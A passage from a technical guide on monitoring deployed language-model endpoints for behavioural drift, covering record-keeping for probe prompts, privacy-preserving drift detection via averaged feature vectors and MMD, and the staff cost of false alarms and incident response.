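For each approved version, the operator should keep the probe prompts, the answers, the settings and the version of the scoring software. Fixed prompts that contain no user data pose little privacy risk, so the operator can keep them for as long as anyone may need to investigate a change.

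### Private prompts

Monitoring live traffic raises privacy concerns. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not reported. This protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. User reports can therefore help engineers diagnose faults as well as detect them.

An operator can also detect some shifts without keeping the text. The random features mentioned earlier turn each prompt x into a vector φ(x), and the squared MMD between two periods is approximately

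$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\left\lVert\bar\varphi_{\text{current}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{reference}}\right\rVert^2,$$

where each φ̄ is the average vector for a period. The operator can store one average per hour and delete the individual vectors. With 1,000 coordinates of four bytes each, a year of hourly averages takes about 35 megabytes. To get a p-value, a program can shuffle whole days or weeks.

An average over very few prompts could still reveal something about one of them, so the operator should set a minimum number of prompts per average. The larger drawback is that once the operator has deleted the prompts, nobody can read the ones behind an alarm. A reasonable compromise is to keep the prompts encrypted for a short, disclosed period, restrict who can read them, and keep only the averages after that.

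### The cost of an alarm

Computing is often the smaller cost. At the prices given earlier, hourly border-input probes cost about $2.20 a year per endpoint, or about $40 a year for 18 routes. A follow-up that collects 500 answers from each of two versions, at 500 tokens per answer, would cost $5 before scoring if the price is $10 per million tokens. Long coding tasks cost much more.

Staff time can cost far more than the probes. If each of the 18 routes averages one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the operator gets about 158 false alarms a year. At two hours each, these take about 315 hours. Setting each monitor to average one false alarm a year reduces this to 36 hours, but real changes then take longer to detect.

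Naveed and colleagues find that tools automate most detection and alerting but leave much of the investigation to people. The operator should therefore decide in advance who investigates, who can stop a release, and who covers for them. The person on call should be able to disable a feature before anyone has found the cause if the behavior is severe, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. The team can wait for more data on a small shift in word choice.
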